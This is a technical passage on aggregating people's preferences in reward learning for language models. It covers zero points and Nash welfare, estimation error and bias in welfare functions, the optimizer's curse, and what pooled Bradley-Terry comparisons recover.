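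Another remedy is to use a welfare function that accepts negative numbers, such as the minimum or exponential welfare, though the developer would still have to choose a zero for each person. A third is to keep Nash welfare and lower everyone's zero until all values are positive.

### A large constant makes Nash welfare nearly utilitarian

Zhong and colleagues write party i's reward as θ_i · φ(x) + C_0, with the same C_0 for all parties. If every θ_i has length at most B and every φ(x) has length at most L, no reward can be below C_0 − BL, so they require C_0 > BL, which keeps every reward positive. Comparisons don't determine which value above BL to use.

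The choice affects how much the rule cares about inequality. Let U_i be party i's value before adding C_0, and let m and s² be the mean and variance of the U_i across parties. Nash welfare is the exponential of the average of log(C_0 + U_i). For large C_0,

log(C_0 + U_i) ≈ log C_0 + U_i/C_0 − U_i²/(2C_0²).

The average of U_i² is m² + s². Averaging the logarithms therefore gives

log C_0 + m/C_0 − (m² + s²)/(2C_0²).

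Taking the exponential, and keeping terms up to 1/C_0, cancels the m² and leaves

Nash welfare ≈ C_0 + m − s²/(2C_0).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is utilitarian welfare, and the third is a penalty for inequality that disappears as C_0 grows. The exact figures for the running example show the change:

| C_0 | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.24 | B |
| 2 | 4.24 | 4.24 | Tie |
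| 10 | 12.41 | 12.25 | A |
| 100 | 102.49 | 102.25 | A |

A has a higher mean reward than B, but B's rewards are more equal. When C_0 is above 2, Nash welfare also ranks A higher. At C_0 = 100, A's advantage in Nash welfare is 0.24, close to its 0.25 advantage in mean reward.

For small negative a, exponential welfare is approximately m + a s²/2, so Nash welfare with a large C_0 behaves like exponential welfare with a = −1/C_0. Setting C_0 to 100 gives about the same concern for inequality as setting a to −0.01, although one would expect much more from the name "Nash".

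Requiring C_0 to exceed BL tends to have this effect, because C_0 must be large enough for the worst reward that the limits permit, even if no realistic policy comes close to it. If B and L are both 10, C_0 must be greater than 100, while the values of actual policies might differ by only 2 or 3. Adding a constant that large to keep the mathematics valid would then remove most of the reason for choosing Nash welfare.

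The constant also changes what approximate efficiency means. Zhong and colleagues call a policy τ-approximately Pareto efficient if no other policy could multiply one party's value by 1 + τ or more without lowering anybody else's. Suppose τ = 1% and a party's value is 2 before adding the constant. At C_0 = 0, an approximately efficient policy leaves that party less than 0.02 below what it could get without lowering anybody else's value. At C_0 = 100, the party's value becomes 102, so the shortfall can be anything under 1.02, which is half the difference between A and B for Ann.

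### How the reference affects coverage

Comparisons have to represent both the policy that the developer hopes to find and the reference. Zhan and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient. For each candidate reward r, it divides

the average error of r in the difference between target and reference

by

the root-mean-square error of r on the compared pairs,

and takes the largest ratio, or 0 if all ratios are negative. A large coefficient means that a reward could look accurate on the compared pairs and still be badly wrong about the target's advantage. For a fixed error in the final policy, the number of comparisons that their guarantee requires grows with the square of the coefficient.

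If the reference and the target are the same, the coefficient is 0, because there is no difference to estimate. If the reference is the distribution behind one side of the comparisons, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target to its probability on the other side. For example, if the target produces no trajectory more than four times as often as the other side does, the coefficient is at most 2.

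A reference far from the data can increase the number of comparisons a guarantee requires. Suppose rewards are linear in accuracy and formality. Between the compared responses, the average squared difference is 1 for accuracy and 0.01 for formality, and the two differences are unrelated. The target policy is more accurate than the reference by 1. If both are equally formal, the linear version of the coefficient, which Zhan and colleagues take from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, is 1. If they also differ in formality by 1, the coefficient is √(1 + 1/0.01), or about 10, and the guarantee requires 101 times as many comparisons for the same target policy.

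The moral and statistical uses of a reference can conflict. "No answer" may be a sensible zero point for measuring gains, but if annotators never compared anything with it, their data may not cover it. If the developer uses the data distribution as the statistical baseline, they still have to estimate the difference between each person's value under that distribution and their value with no answer.

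Zhong and colleagues use a coefficient that depends on the target policy's average features, without subtracting a reference, and take the largest result across parties. Suppose the target has accuracy 11, the reference has accuracy 10, and both have zero formality. With the same data, the coefficient is 1 with the reference subtracted and 11 without. Measuring accuracy from a different origin would change the 11 but not the 1.

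Zhong and colleagues have a reason to work with levels, since Nash and egalitarian welfare both depend on them. Utilitarian welfare doesn't, so subtracting a reference would have been enough for that rule, but they use the same coefficient for all three.

### Identifying constraints and standard errors

A developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model uses a reference even without mentioning one, because the software has to fix the free constant somehow. The choice affects the uncertainty the software reports for each reward. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) compare the usual conventions in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*.

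Suppose Ann compares three equally good responses. She compares A with B 400 times, but compares C only 8 times with each of the others. The large-sample standard errors are:

| Convention | A | B | C | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C has reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A has reward 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Rewards sum to 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The difference between A and B is equally certain under every convention. But setting C to 0 makes A and B look uncertain and C look perfectly known, even though C has the least data. Wu and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen reference option spreads its uncertainty to the others. They prove that the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint, and they recommend it in practice.

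The choice of zero point can change a decision if the developer subtracts a margin of error from each reported reward. Suppose A is estimated to be 0.6 better than C, with a standard error of about 0.5, and the developer subtracts two standard errors. With C set to 0, A scores −0.4 and C scores 0, so C wins. With A set to 0, A scores 0 and C scores −1.6, so A wins. The data are the same, but the subtraction penalizes whichever option is not the reference. A developer who wants to protect users from a change for the worse should therefore choose the reference for that purpose, rather than accept whichever option the software set to 0.

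Making the rewards sum to 0 is equivalent to using a reference distribution that chooses every fitted option equally often. In the earlier example with options A to D, this gives the zero points in the data-distribution row, which are 1.25 for Ann and −0.375 for Bob. A developer who fits rewards this way and then applies exponential welfare at a = −1 will pick A. The small total variance is a good reason to report rewards on that scale, but it is not evidence about whether Ann and Bob are equally well off at zero.

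## How errors in individual rewards change the collective objective

Even after the developer has settled everyone's zero point and unit, the fitted rewards still contain estimation error, because each person answers a limited number of questions. When the developer is choosing for one person, these errors matter if they change which option looks best. When the developer is choosing for a group, they also change how much influence each person has. Who gains influence and who loses it depends on the welfare function and on how the developer fitted the rewards.

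### Comparisons measure strong preferences worst

If Ann compares x with y n times and picks x with probability p, the variance of her fitted reward gap is about

1 / (n p (1 − p)).

With 50 answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.44 when the true gap is 2 and 1.06 when it is 4. At a gap of 4, Ann picks y less than 2% of the time, so the estimate depends on about one answer out of 50. There is a 40% chance that she never picks y in those 50 answers, in which case the fitted gap is infinite.

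Sun and colleagues find the same factor, 1/(p(1 − p)), in their error bound for neural-network reward models, and they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. Responses can also be too close, because the standard error is smallest relative to the gap when the gap is about 2.4. Measuring the gap of 4 directly with 50 comparisons gives a standard error of 1.06. If the developer instead compares each response 25 times with a third one halfway between them, the standard error falls to 0.87. If the 50 comparisons are spread over four steps of 1, it rises to 1.28.

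Annotators pick the better of two responses more often when the gap between the responses' rewards is larger. In an example from Sun and colleagues, annotators pick the better response 67% of the time, and 84% of the time if the variance of the rewards is ten times larger. This greater accuracy helps recover the order of the responses, but not the sizes of the gaps, which are needed to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

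From here on, v_i is person i's true value under some option and s_i is the standard error of its estimate. We assume that each estimate is right on average. This is nearly true of fitted gaps, which are too large by about 0.07 at a gap of 2 with 50 answers. The assumption lets us isolate the biases that come from the welfare function itself.

### How far one person's error travels

Under utilitarian welfare, independent errors average out. If each of 100 people's values has a standard error of 0.5, their mean has a standard error of 0.05. Adding more people doesn't reduce an error they all share. If the reward model overrates long answers by 0.3 for everybody, the mean for a long answer is also 0.3 too high.

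Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, provide some evidence on shared errors. They had language models judge travel plans for groups, and reworded each plan in 55 ways that left its content unchanged, so any difference in score between versions was an error. In one test, the judge rated each traveller's satisfaction separately and the researchers averaged the ratings. The variance of the average was 0.60 with two travellers and 0.72 with eight, whereas independent errors of constant size would have cut it from 0.60 to 0.15. Rewording probably shifted all the travellers' ratings together, although the plans for eight people also differed from those for two.

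When the judge also chose the travellers' weights, the variance with eight travellers was 0.96. Zheng and colleagues show that unstable weights do more harm the more satisfaction varies from person to person, and none if everyone is equally satisfied. The other three welfare functions have a similar problem built in, because the weight on each person depends on that person's estimated value. The table shows how much welfare changes per unit of error in one person's value for the running example's option A, which gives Ann 4 and Bob 1.

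| Rule | Change in welfare per unit of error | Ann | Bob | Bob, if his value were 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1/N | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Egalitarian | 1 for the worst-off person, 0 for others | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, a = −1 | exp(a v_i) / Σ exp(a v_j) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Nash (W) | W / (N v_i) | 0.25 | 1 | 10 |

The minimum includes the full error in the value of whoever looks worst off, however many people are included. Exponential welfare behaves almost the same way when one person is much worse off than the rest. Nash welfare is the only one of the four whose sensitivity to errors has no upper limit, because that sensitivity has v_i in the denominator and grows as v_i approaches zero.

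As an extreme example, suppose each response is worth either 1 or 0 to each of ten people. Nine always get 1, and the tenth gets 1 from one response in a thousand. Nash welfare is 0.001 to the power of 1/10, or 0.50. A developer who samples 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of seeing none worth 1 to the tenth person, and would then estimate Nash welfare as 0. A larger sample would solve this case, but the same problem would recur if the tenth person's good responses were rarer. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which designs allocation methods that must not depend much on any one person's data, uses utilitarian welfare for this reason.

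Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, concludes that a fixed sample size cannot, in general, guarantee accurate estimates of some welfare functions, including the geometric mean. Cousins proposes measuring people's losses instead and minimising an aggregate that gives extra weight to large losses. An error in one person's loss then never changes the aggregate by more than the error itself. But minimising such an aggregate generally isn't equivalent to maximising a welfare function, so a developer who switches for stability may also change the value judgement.

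Zhong and colleagues nevertheless prove error bounds that shrink at the same rate for Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian welfare, because their constant C_0 keeps every value away from zero. If everyone's value is off by the same small amount, Nash welfare is off by at most about (C_0 + BL)/(C_0 − BL) times that amount, where BL is again the limit on rewards before adding C_0. This multiple is 3 if C_0 is twice BL, but 201 if C_0 is only 1% above BL. The error falls at the same rate with more data in both cases, but it may be far larger in the second. Raising C_0 makes the estimate more stable by making Nash welfare more like the mean.

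A small error in the group's welfare can be a large one for one of its members. With 100 parties, a policy whose Nash welfare is within 1% of the best could still leave room to raise one party's value by 170% without lowering anyone else's, since multiplying one value by 2.7 multiplies the geometric mean by only 2.7^(1/100), or about 1.01. This is why Zhong and colleagues' guarantee of approximate Pareto efficiency weakens in proportion to the number of parties. Utilitarian welfare has the same weakness, since raising one person's value by 1 raises the mean of 100 values by only 0.01.

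### Curvature turns noise into bias

If estimates are right on average, their mean is too, but a curved function of them can still be biased. *Correcting Convexity Bias in Function and Functional Estimate* (2022) points out that this bias can be large when the function curves sharply or when there are few observations.

Nash welfare depends on the logarithms of the values, and the average of log(v + error) is about

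log v − s²/(2v²).

Noise with a standard error of s = 0.5 in the estimate of a person's value v lowers the log value on average by 0.03 if v = 2 and by 0.125 if v = 1. It also makes the rule give the person more weight. On average, the noise multiplies the estimated benefit of a small increase in v by about 1 + s²/v², which adds 6% at v = 2 and 25% at v = 1.

For exponential welfare with normally distributed errors, the result is exact. The average of exp(a(v + error)) is exp(a v + a² s²/2), so the rule treats a badly measured person as if their value were

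v + a s²/2.

At a = −1 and s = 1, that is 0.5 below the truth. If the standard error is the same for every option, this has the same effect as the hidden constants discussed earlier and multiplies the person's weight by exp(a² s²/2), or 1.65, on average. Any one person's multiplier is random and is below 1 half the time, but the combined weight of a thousand badly measured people will be close to 1.65 times what it should be.

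The minimum has the largest bias when people are about equally well off. If ten people have the same true value and independent normal errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard errors too low, and with 100 people this rises to 2.51. The bias is close to zero if one person is far worse off than everyone else, because errors then rarely change who looks worst off.

When some people's rewards are estimated less precisely than others', a welfare function that uses the minimum favours the people with the least precise estimates. Suppose ten people have equal true values, and the standard error is 0.25 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth. The tenth person looks worst off about 36% of the time, compared with 10% if all the estimates were equally precise.

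A developer may also have data from only a sample of the people affected, which biases the welfare estimate in the opposite direction from errors in people's rewards. Suppose 95% of a population get a reward of 3 and 5% get 0, so that exponential welfare at a = −1 is 2.33. A random sample of 20 people includes nobody from the 5% more than a third of the time. The average estimate across samples of 20 is 2.44, higher than the true value of 2.33.

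*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) studies this second bias for a risk measure that has the same formula, with chance outcomes in place of people. The paper's bound on the bias for n samples is proportional to exp(2λ)/(λ n), where λ corresponds to −a. Raising λ from 1 to 3 makes the bound about 18 times larger.

### Groups with few comparisons

Rules that care about inequality tend to give more weight to people with noisy estimates. This doesn't necessarily help those people, because the policy responds to errors in their estimated rewards as well as to their preferences. Cousins (2022) warns in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* that a planner is more likely to overfit to groups with little data, so a model can look fair in training but be systematically biased against them.

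The best measurements of this effect concern MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed in the paper of the same name to protect minorities. The method fits a reward for each group and then maximises the lowest group's value. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested it with a minority that supplied only a small share of the comparisons. They simulated two groups with known rewards, so they could also train a policy on the true rewards as a benchmark for perfect information.

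In the first test, a language model continued film reviews. The majority liked short continuations, while the minority mainly liked positive ones. In the second, a model solved school mathematics problems, and the minority liked long step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. "Shared features" is the researchers' own method, which learns features of the responses from everyone's comparisons and then how each group weighs them.

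| Minority's share of comparisons | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Every row uses the same egalitarian objective, so the shortfall from the last row comes from learning the rewards. In the mathematics test, shared features helped when the minority had little data but did worse than separate rewards once the minority's share reached 15%. This would fit with sharing reducing noise but making the groups look more alike than they are. MaxMin also scored lower at 5% than at 1%, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

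Mukherjee and colleagues' theory seems to overstate the benefit of pooling comparisons across groups. In their lemma, each group's error shrinks as the total number of comparisons from all groups grows. But only a group's own comparisons reveal how it weighs the shared features, so other groups' data couldn't identify the weights of a group that had made no comparisons. Zhong and colleagues also use shared features, but one part of their bound shrinks as more parties join and another depends on the number of comparisons per party. If parties supply different numbers, the bound uses the smallest.

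Egalitarian welfare also requires knowing which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many extra comparisons are enough to identify it. Halving the gap between that group and the next (on a measure based on how spread out each group's ideal policy is) multiplies this number by about 16. Misidentifying the worst-off group does little harm if the two groups are almost equally well off and want similar things, but it can do a lot if they want opposite things.

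### Regularisation can take weight away

Developers rarely use raw maximum-likelihood estimates, partly because these can be infinite. The usual remedy, which Fang and colleagues describe, is to add a penalty on large rewards or, equivalently, a prior centred on zero. The penalty shrinks everyone's fitted reward gaps towards zero, especially for people who have answered few questions.

Suppose Ann picks A in 9 of 10 comparisons with B, and Bob picks B in 85 of 100. Without a penalty, the fitted reward gaps are 2.20 for Ann and 1.73 for Bob, so the sum of their rewards favours A. With a normal prior on each gap (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the gaps shrink to 1.24 and 1.61, and the sum favours B. The result changes because the developer asked Ann fewer questions, so the prior shrinks her gap more.

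An extreme result from ten answers is more likely to be a fluke than one from a hundred, so shrinking gives a better estimate of each person's gap if the prior correctly describes how preferences vary across people. For a utilitarian, the best estimate of the total is the sum of the best estimates of these individual gaps.

The argument fails for a group whose preferences differ systematically from the prior. If most members of a minority prefer A by about 2 and each has answered ten questions, a prior centred on zero shrinks all of their estimated gaps in the same direction, so adding more members doesn't correct the total. A prior centred on the group's own average would avoid most of this error, if the developer knows who belongs to the group.

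Under egalitarian welfare, shrinkage can instead give someone too much influence. Suppose zero means having no answer. Dana has answered very few questions and truly gains 2 from A and 3 from B, but shrinkage turns these gains into 0.2 and 0.3. If everyone else's fitted gains are above 0.3, Dana looks worst off under both options. The rule then picks B because Dana's fitted gain is 0.1 higher under B, even if the others gain much less from B than from A.

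### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated welfare adds another bias. Suppose ten policies all have a true welfare of 1, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will average 1.31, so the chosen policy will probably produce less welfare than estimated. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as regression to the mean.

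Under egalitarian welfare, which scores a policy by its worst-off person, errors in individual rewards create two opposite biases. Taking the minimum across people makes the estimate too low, while choosing the policy with the highest estimate makes it too high. Suppose ten people each have a value of 1 under each of ten policies, and each value is estimated with an independent standard error of 0.5. A policy's estimated minimum is 0.23 on average, and the highest of the ten minimums is about 0.65. The true minimum is 1, so the chosen policy would turn out better than estimated. With this much noise, the highest estimate usually exceeds the true value only when there are more than about 700 independent policies to choose from. Training a language model searches over far more policies than that, though their errors are related.

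In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) measured the size of the curse outside AI training by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities. They built the data so that no assignment rule could raise employment above the level under random assignment. A standard method, which uses a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee assignment report gains of 22% to 75%. The method could have produced those gains without any real benefit, though this doesn't show that they are false.

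A common precaution is to split the data, choose the policy with one half and evaluate it with the other. This works if the estimates are right on average, because the errors in the two halves are independent. Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail if the model is wrong or regularised, because the estimates from both halves then have the same bias. For example, suppose one kind of response has a true reward of −3, but people have rarely compared it with anything, so each half of the data gives it a fitted reward of −0.3. This is higher than the reward of a well-measured response at −1, so the developer chooses the worse response using the first half and gets the same wrong estimate from the second.

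The developer can run a more reliable check without the reward model by asking people to compare new responses from the chosen policy with responses from the old one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* goes further by favouring policies that are likely to show a statistically significant improvement in a later test. This is a cautious approach, and it tends to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data.

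### An example with two opposite mistakes

Suppose half of a large population have Ann's rewards (4 from A and 2 from B) and half have Bob's (1 from A and 2.5 from B). The developer knows the rewards of the Bob-like people almost exactly, but the fitted rewards of the Ann-like people have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1.5. The table shows each option's estimated welfare under several treatments of the data.

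| Data used | Utilitarian, A | Utilitarian, B | Exponential (a = −1), A | Exponential (a = −1), B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.64 | 2.22 |
| Noisy estimates | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Noisy estimates, shrunk by half | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Half of the comparisons | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.31 | 0.38 |
| Noisy estimates, bias removed | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.64 | 2.22 |
| Four times the comparisons from Ann-like people | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.63 | 2.03 |

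With the true rewards, the utilitarian choice is A and the exponential choice is B, as before. Noise doesn't affect the utilitarian choice, but it switches the exponential choice to A because it roughly triples the weight of the Ann-like people. Shrinking their rewards by half, as a prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 would, switches the utilitarian choice to B and leaves the exponential choice at A. The developer would then get both decisions wrong, giving the Ann-like people too little weight in the utilitarian choice and too much in the exponential one.

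Splitting the data makes the exponential estimate worse. Each half has fewer comparisons per person, so it is noisier and favours A by a wider margin than the full data did. Because the two halves agree, the developer might be wrongly reassured.

For exponential welfare with normal errors, the developer can remove the bias by subtracting a s_i²/2 from each fitted reward, which at a = −1 means adding 1.125 for each person like Ann. This requires a good estimate of s_i, which is hardest to get for people with few comparisons. In a small group, the random part of the error would also remain after the correction. *Debiased Machine Learning U-statistics* (2022) gives corrected estimators for the family of rules that runs from the mean through Nash welfare to the minimum. They require that few people have values near zero, and this requirement gets stricter as the rule penalizes inequality more.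 The paper calls the limiting case, the minimum, hard to deal with even when the values are observed directly.

More comparisons from the Ann-like people would reduce the random error and the bias, and would also weaken shrinkage. The same number of extra comparisons from the Bob-like people would change almost nothing. Cousins's 2022 paper proposes progressive sampling, in which the planner collects data in stages instead of fixing the sample size in advance. A developer could use the stages to direct new questions to the people whose errors affect the decision most.

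## What pooled comparisons lose and what extra questions recover

Fitting a separate reward for each person requires several answers per person and a record of who gave them. Many data sets have neither, so the developer sees only what share of the answers favours each option. The utilitarian mean needs the least information of the welfare functions discussed so far, because adding a different constant to each person's reward doesn't change its ranking. But comparisons don't determine even the mean when there is no record of who made them.

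Suppose half of all answers favour option A over option B. The table shows three populations that would produce this result under the Bradley-Terry model at the standard noise level. A person's gap is their reward from A minus their reward from B.

| Population | Gaps | Answers for A | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everyone | 50% | 0 |
| Split | +5 for a third, −1.08 for two thirds | 50% | +0.95 |
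| Mirror image | −5 for a third, +1.08 for two thirds | 50% | −0.95 |

A utilitarian should choose A in the split population and B in its mirror image, but the answers look the same in both, however many people respond. In the split population, A's strong supporters already pick it 99% of the time. If their gap were 50 instead of 5, A's overall share would rise only to 50.2%, while the mean gap would rise to about 16.

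Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of the impossibility for people who never make mistakes. For any method that turns unlimited anonymous comparisons into a reward, there is some population for which that reward ranks the options differently from the mean. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the impossibility to any continuous link function, given at least two options and two types of people. As Halpern and colleagues explain, only a linear link would avoid the problem, because the average choice probability would then depend only on the average gap. A link can be linear only over a limited range, since probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

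### What the pooled fit computes

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when a developer fits one Bradley-Terry reward to everybody's answers, the reward ranks responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a response drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the comparisons.

The proof takes two steps. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can improve the likelihood, so for every response y

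average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where σ is the logistic function and z is a random comparison response. The left side is y's Borda score. The right side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted reward. This assumes unlimited data, a separate reward for each response, and pairs whose two members come independently from the same distribution.

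The ranking therefore depends on which other responses the developer included. Suppose half the population has Ann's rewards from the running example (4 from A, 2 from B), half has Bob's (1 from A, 2.5 from B), and a third response, C, gives everyone 0. The table shows the Borda scores when all responses are equally common, counting half a win when a response is compared with itself.

| Responses compared | A | B |
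|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 62.9% | 62.4% |
| A, B and two near-identical versions of C | 68.6% | 69.3% |

A beats B 53% of the time, but B beats C more often than A does (90% versus 86%). The second version of C gives more weight to comparisons with C, which puts B ahead even though nobody's rewards have changed and A has the higher mean in both rows.

Near-duplicates are common because developers sample responses from a language model, which tends to rephrase the same few answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors that weights each response by the share of the response space closer to it than to any other response. If the two versions of C split the weight that C had alone, A ranks first again. But someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between two texts.

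Shirali and colleagues tested how often the comparison distribution affects the Borda ranking, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents and ranked the answer options under different distributions. Changing the distribution could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the probability from one set of options to another was enough to cause a change.

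Borda scores also favour options that many people find acceptable over options that a few people love. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of people judge summaries. One type gives long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0, another has the opposite taste in length, and a third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. The pooled fit ranks medium summaries first, which is a mistake for a utilitarian because their mean is 1, while long and short summaries both have a mean of 1.33. Medium summaries do maximise egalitarian welfare here, since nobody gives them 0, but the pooled fit doesn't match the egalitarian choice in general.

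People can also gain by answering dishonestly, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. With A, B and a single C, A wins narrowly when everyone answers honestly. People like Bob honestly choose A over C 73% of the time, but if they did so only 69% of the time, their favourite, B, would win.

### Whose preferences the pooled fit discounts

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, calculate how much influence each person has. They assume that rewards are linear in the features and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's feature weights, in which each person counts in proportion to

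average of p (1 − p),

where p is the person's probability of choosing one response over the other. People whose answers are nearly certain therefore count for less.

In Aouad and colleagues' setting, p(1 − p) falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of a very strong preference, so a person's total influence levels off. Their conclusion that the people who care most end up ignored therefore overstates the effect. With a single feature of variance 1, someone whose feature weight is 10 has about twice the influence of someone whose weight is 1, compared with ten times under a utilitarian sum. If the developer had fitted each person separately, consistent answers would have increased a person's weight, so pooling reverses part of that effect.

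The pooled fit can even rank response A below response B when every annotator prefers A. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-authors showing that this can happen when rewards are linear in fixed features, because the same few weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. It can't happen if every response has its own free reward, since A then has a higher Borda score than B and so a higher fitted reward.

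Pooled data can give some evidence that people disagree, if the developer adds assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The responses themselves explained 53% of the variation in reward, against 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. With only two options, though, this method couldn't distinguish the indifferent population from the split one, because it predicts a 50% choice rate whenever the mean rewards are equal, whatever their spread.

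### How much welfare can be lost

Mean reward might still be high even if the developer can't maximise it exactly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable mean reward divided by the mean reward of the policy the method chooses, for the worst-case population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible mean reward.

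They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(k(r(x) − r(y))), with the same k for everyone. The largest possible gap in log odds is therefore k. If each person gives one answer and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/2) (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

The pooled fit, used without a KL penalty, has a distortion of at most D(k)².

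| k | Choice probability at the largest gap | Any method, at least | Pooled fit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For the pooled fit, Gölz and colleagues also prove that the guarantee is always worse than D(k) and grows at least as fast as k. They don't say where it lies between k and k². Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses options at random, achieve D(k) exactly.

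The limit of D(k) comes from populations like the split one. Take k = 5 and suppose 2.5% of people get a reward of 1 from one special option and 0 from all others, while everyone else gets 0 from the special option and 0.01 from each of the others. The special option has a mean reward of about 0.025 and the others about 0.010, but every pooled comparison splits evenly, so no method can identify the special option from these comparisons except by luck.

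The pooled fit does much worse when a KL penalty or limit keeps the policy close to its starting point, as in most language-model training. The distortion can then grow exponentially with k. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting policy almost never produces. The fit describes those comparisons well but misorders two responses that are compared less often, and the policy can realistically choose only between those two. If the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, no function of k limits the distortion. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the pooled fit can be when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself.

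Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is set. In the example with the special option, adding 1 to everyone's rewards would change the means to about 1.025 and 1.010, and the loss would look trivial. The bounds apply to rewards whose floor is a meaningful zero for everybody.

### When one comparison per person is enough

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person identifies the response with the highest mean reward, which seems to contradict the account above.

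Suppose that person i's reward is θ_i · φ(x), that every weight vector θ_i has length 1, that people never make mistakes, and that the developer can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction. The developer picks a direction q at random, asks one person about a pair that differs in that direction, and records q if the person prefers the response further along q and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all directions, the record for person i is a constant times θ_i, because the components perpendicular to θ_i cancel. Averaging over people, with one question each, therefore estimates the same constant times the mean of the θ_i. The number of people needed is proportional to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many people.

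The result depends heavily on the assumption about length. If Ann's weights were ten times as long, she would give the same answers, and the method would still treat her weights as having length 1. It recovers the average direction of people's preferences, which matches the mean reward only if everyone's weights are equally long. One comparison per person is thus enough for a utilitarian who has already settled the unit by convention, and this convention depends on how the developer scales the features.

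Even then, one comparison isn't enough for an inequality-averse rule. Suppose half the population has weights θ and half has −θ. Every comparison splits evenly, whatever θ is. A response that lies along θ pleases half the people and displeases the other half, while one at right angles to θ gives everyone a reward of 0. The rule ranks responses at right angles to θ higher, but the developer can't tell from the comparisons which responses those are.

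Linear rewards can also help when people do make mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Fox and co-authors that gives conditions under which single noisy comparisons identify the mean weights. The compared responses must differ by amounts that vary continuously around zero. For small differences the logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so the share of people who choose each response gives the mean gap. If A and B had versions that differed only a hundredth as much, the split population's gaps would be +0.05 and −0.0108, and 50.24% of people would choose A. In the mirror-image population, 49.76% would. The difference from 50% would reach two standard errors after about 180,000 answers. The populations that Gölz and colleagues construct have a fixed list of options, with no such intermediate versions.

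The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues restricts the population instead. They allow any reward function and assume Bradley-Terry noise at the same level for everyone. If people's gaps are spread symmetrically around the mean gap, most answers favour the option with the higher mean, because gaps above the mean are matched by gaps equally far below it. The estimator picks the reward whose order agrees with the most recorded choices, so it recovers the order of the mean rewards but not their sizes. The guarantee doesn't cover the split population, which isn't symmetric.

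The symmetry has to hold for the gaps between options, but the paper's formal assumption covers only each option separately. Suppose three equally common types deviate from the mean by −1, 0 and 1 on option A, and by 0, 1 and −1 on option B. The deviations are symmetric for each option, but the gaps (A minus B) deviate by −1, −1 and 2. If A and B have the same mean, B still gets 53% of the answers, and it would keep its majority if A's mean were slightly higher. It is enough for all the deviations to be jointly symmetric, as in a normal distribution.

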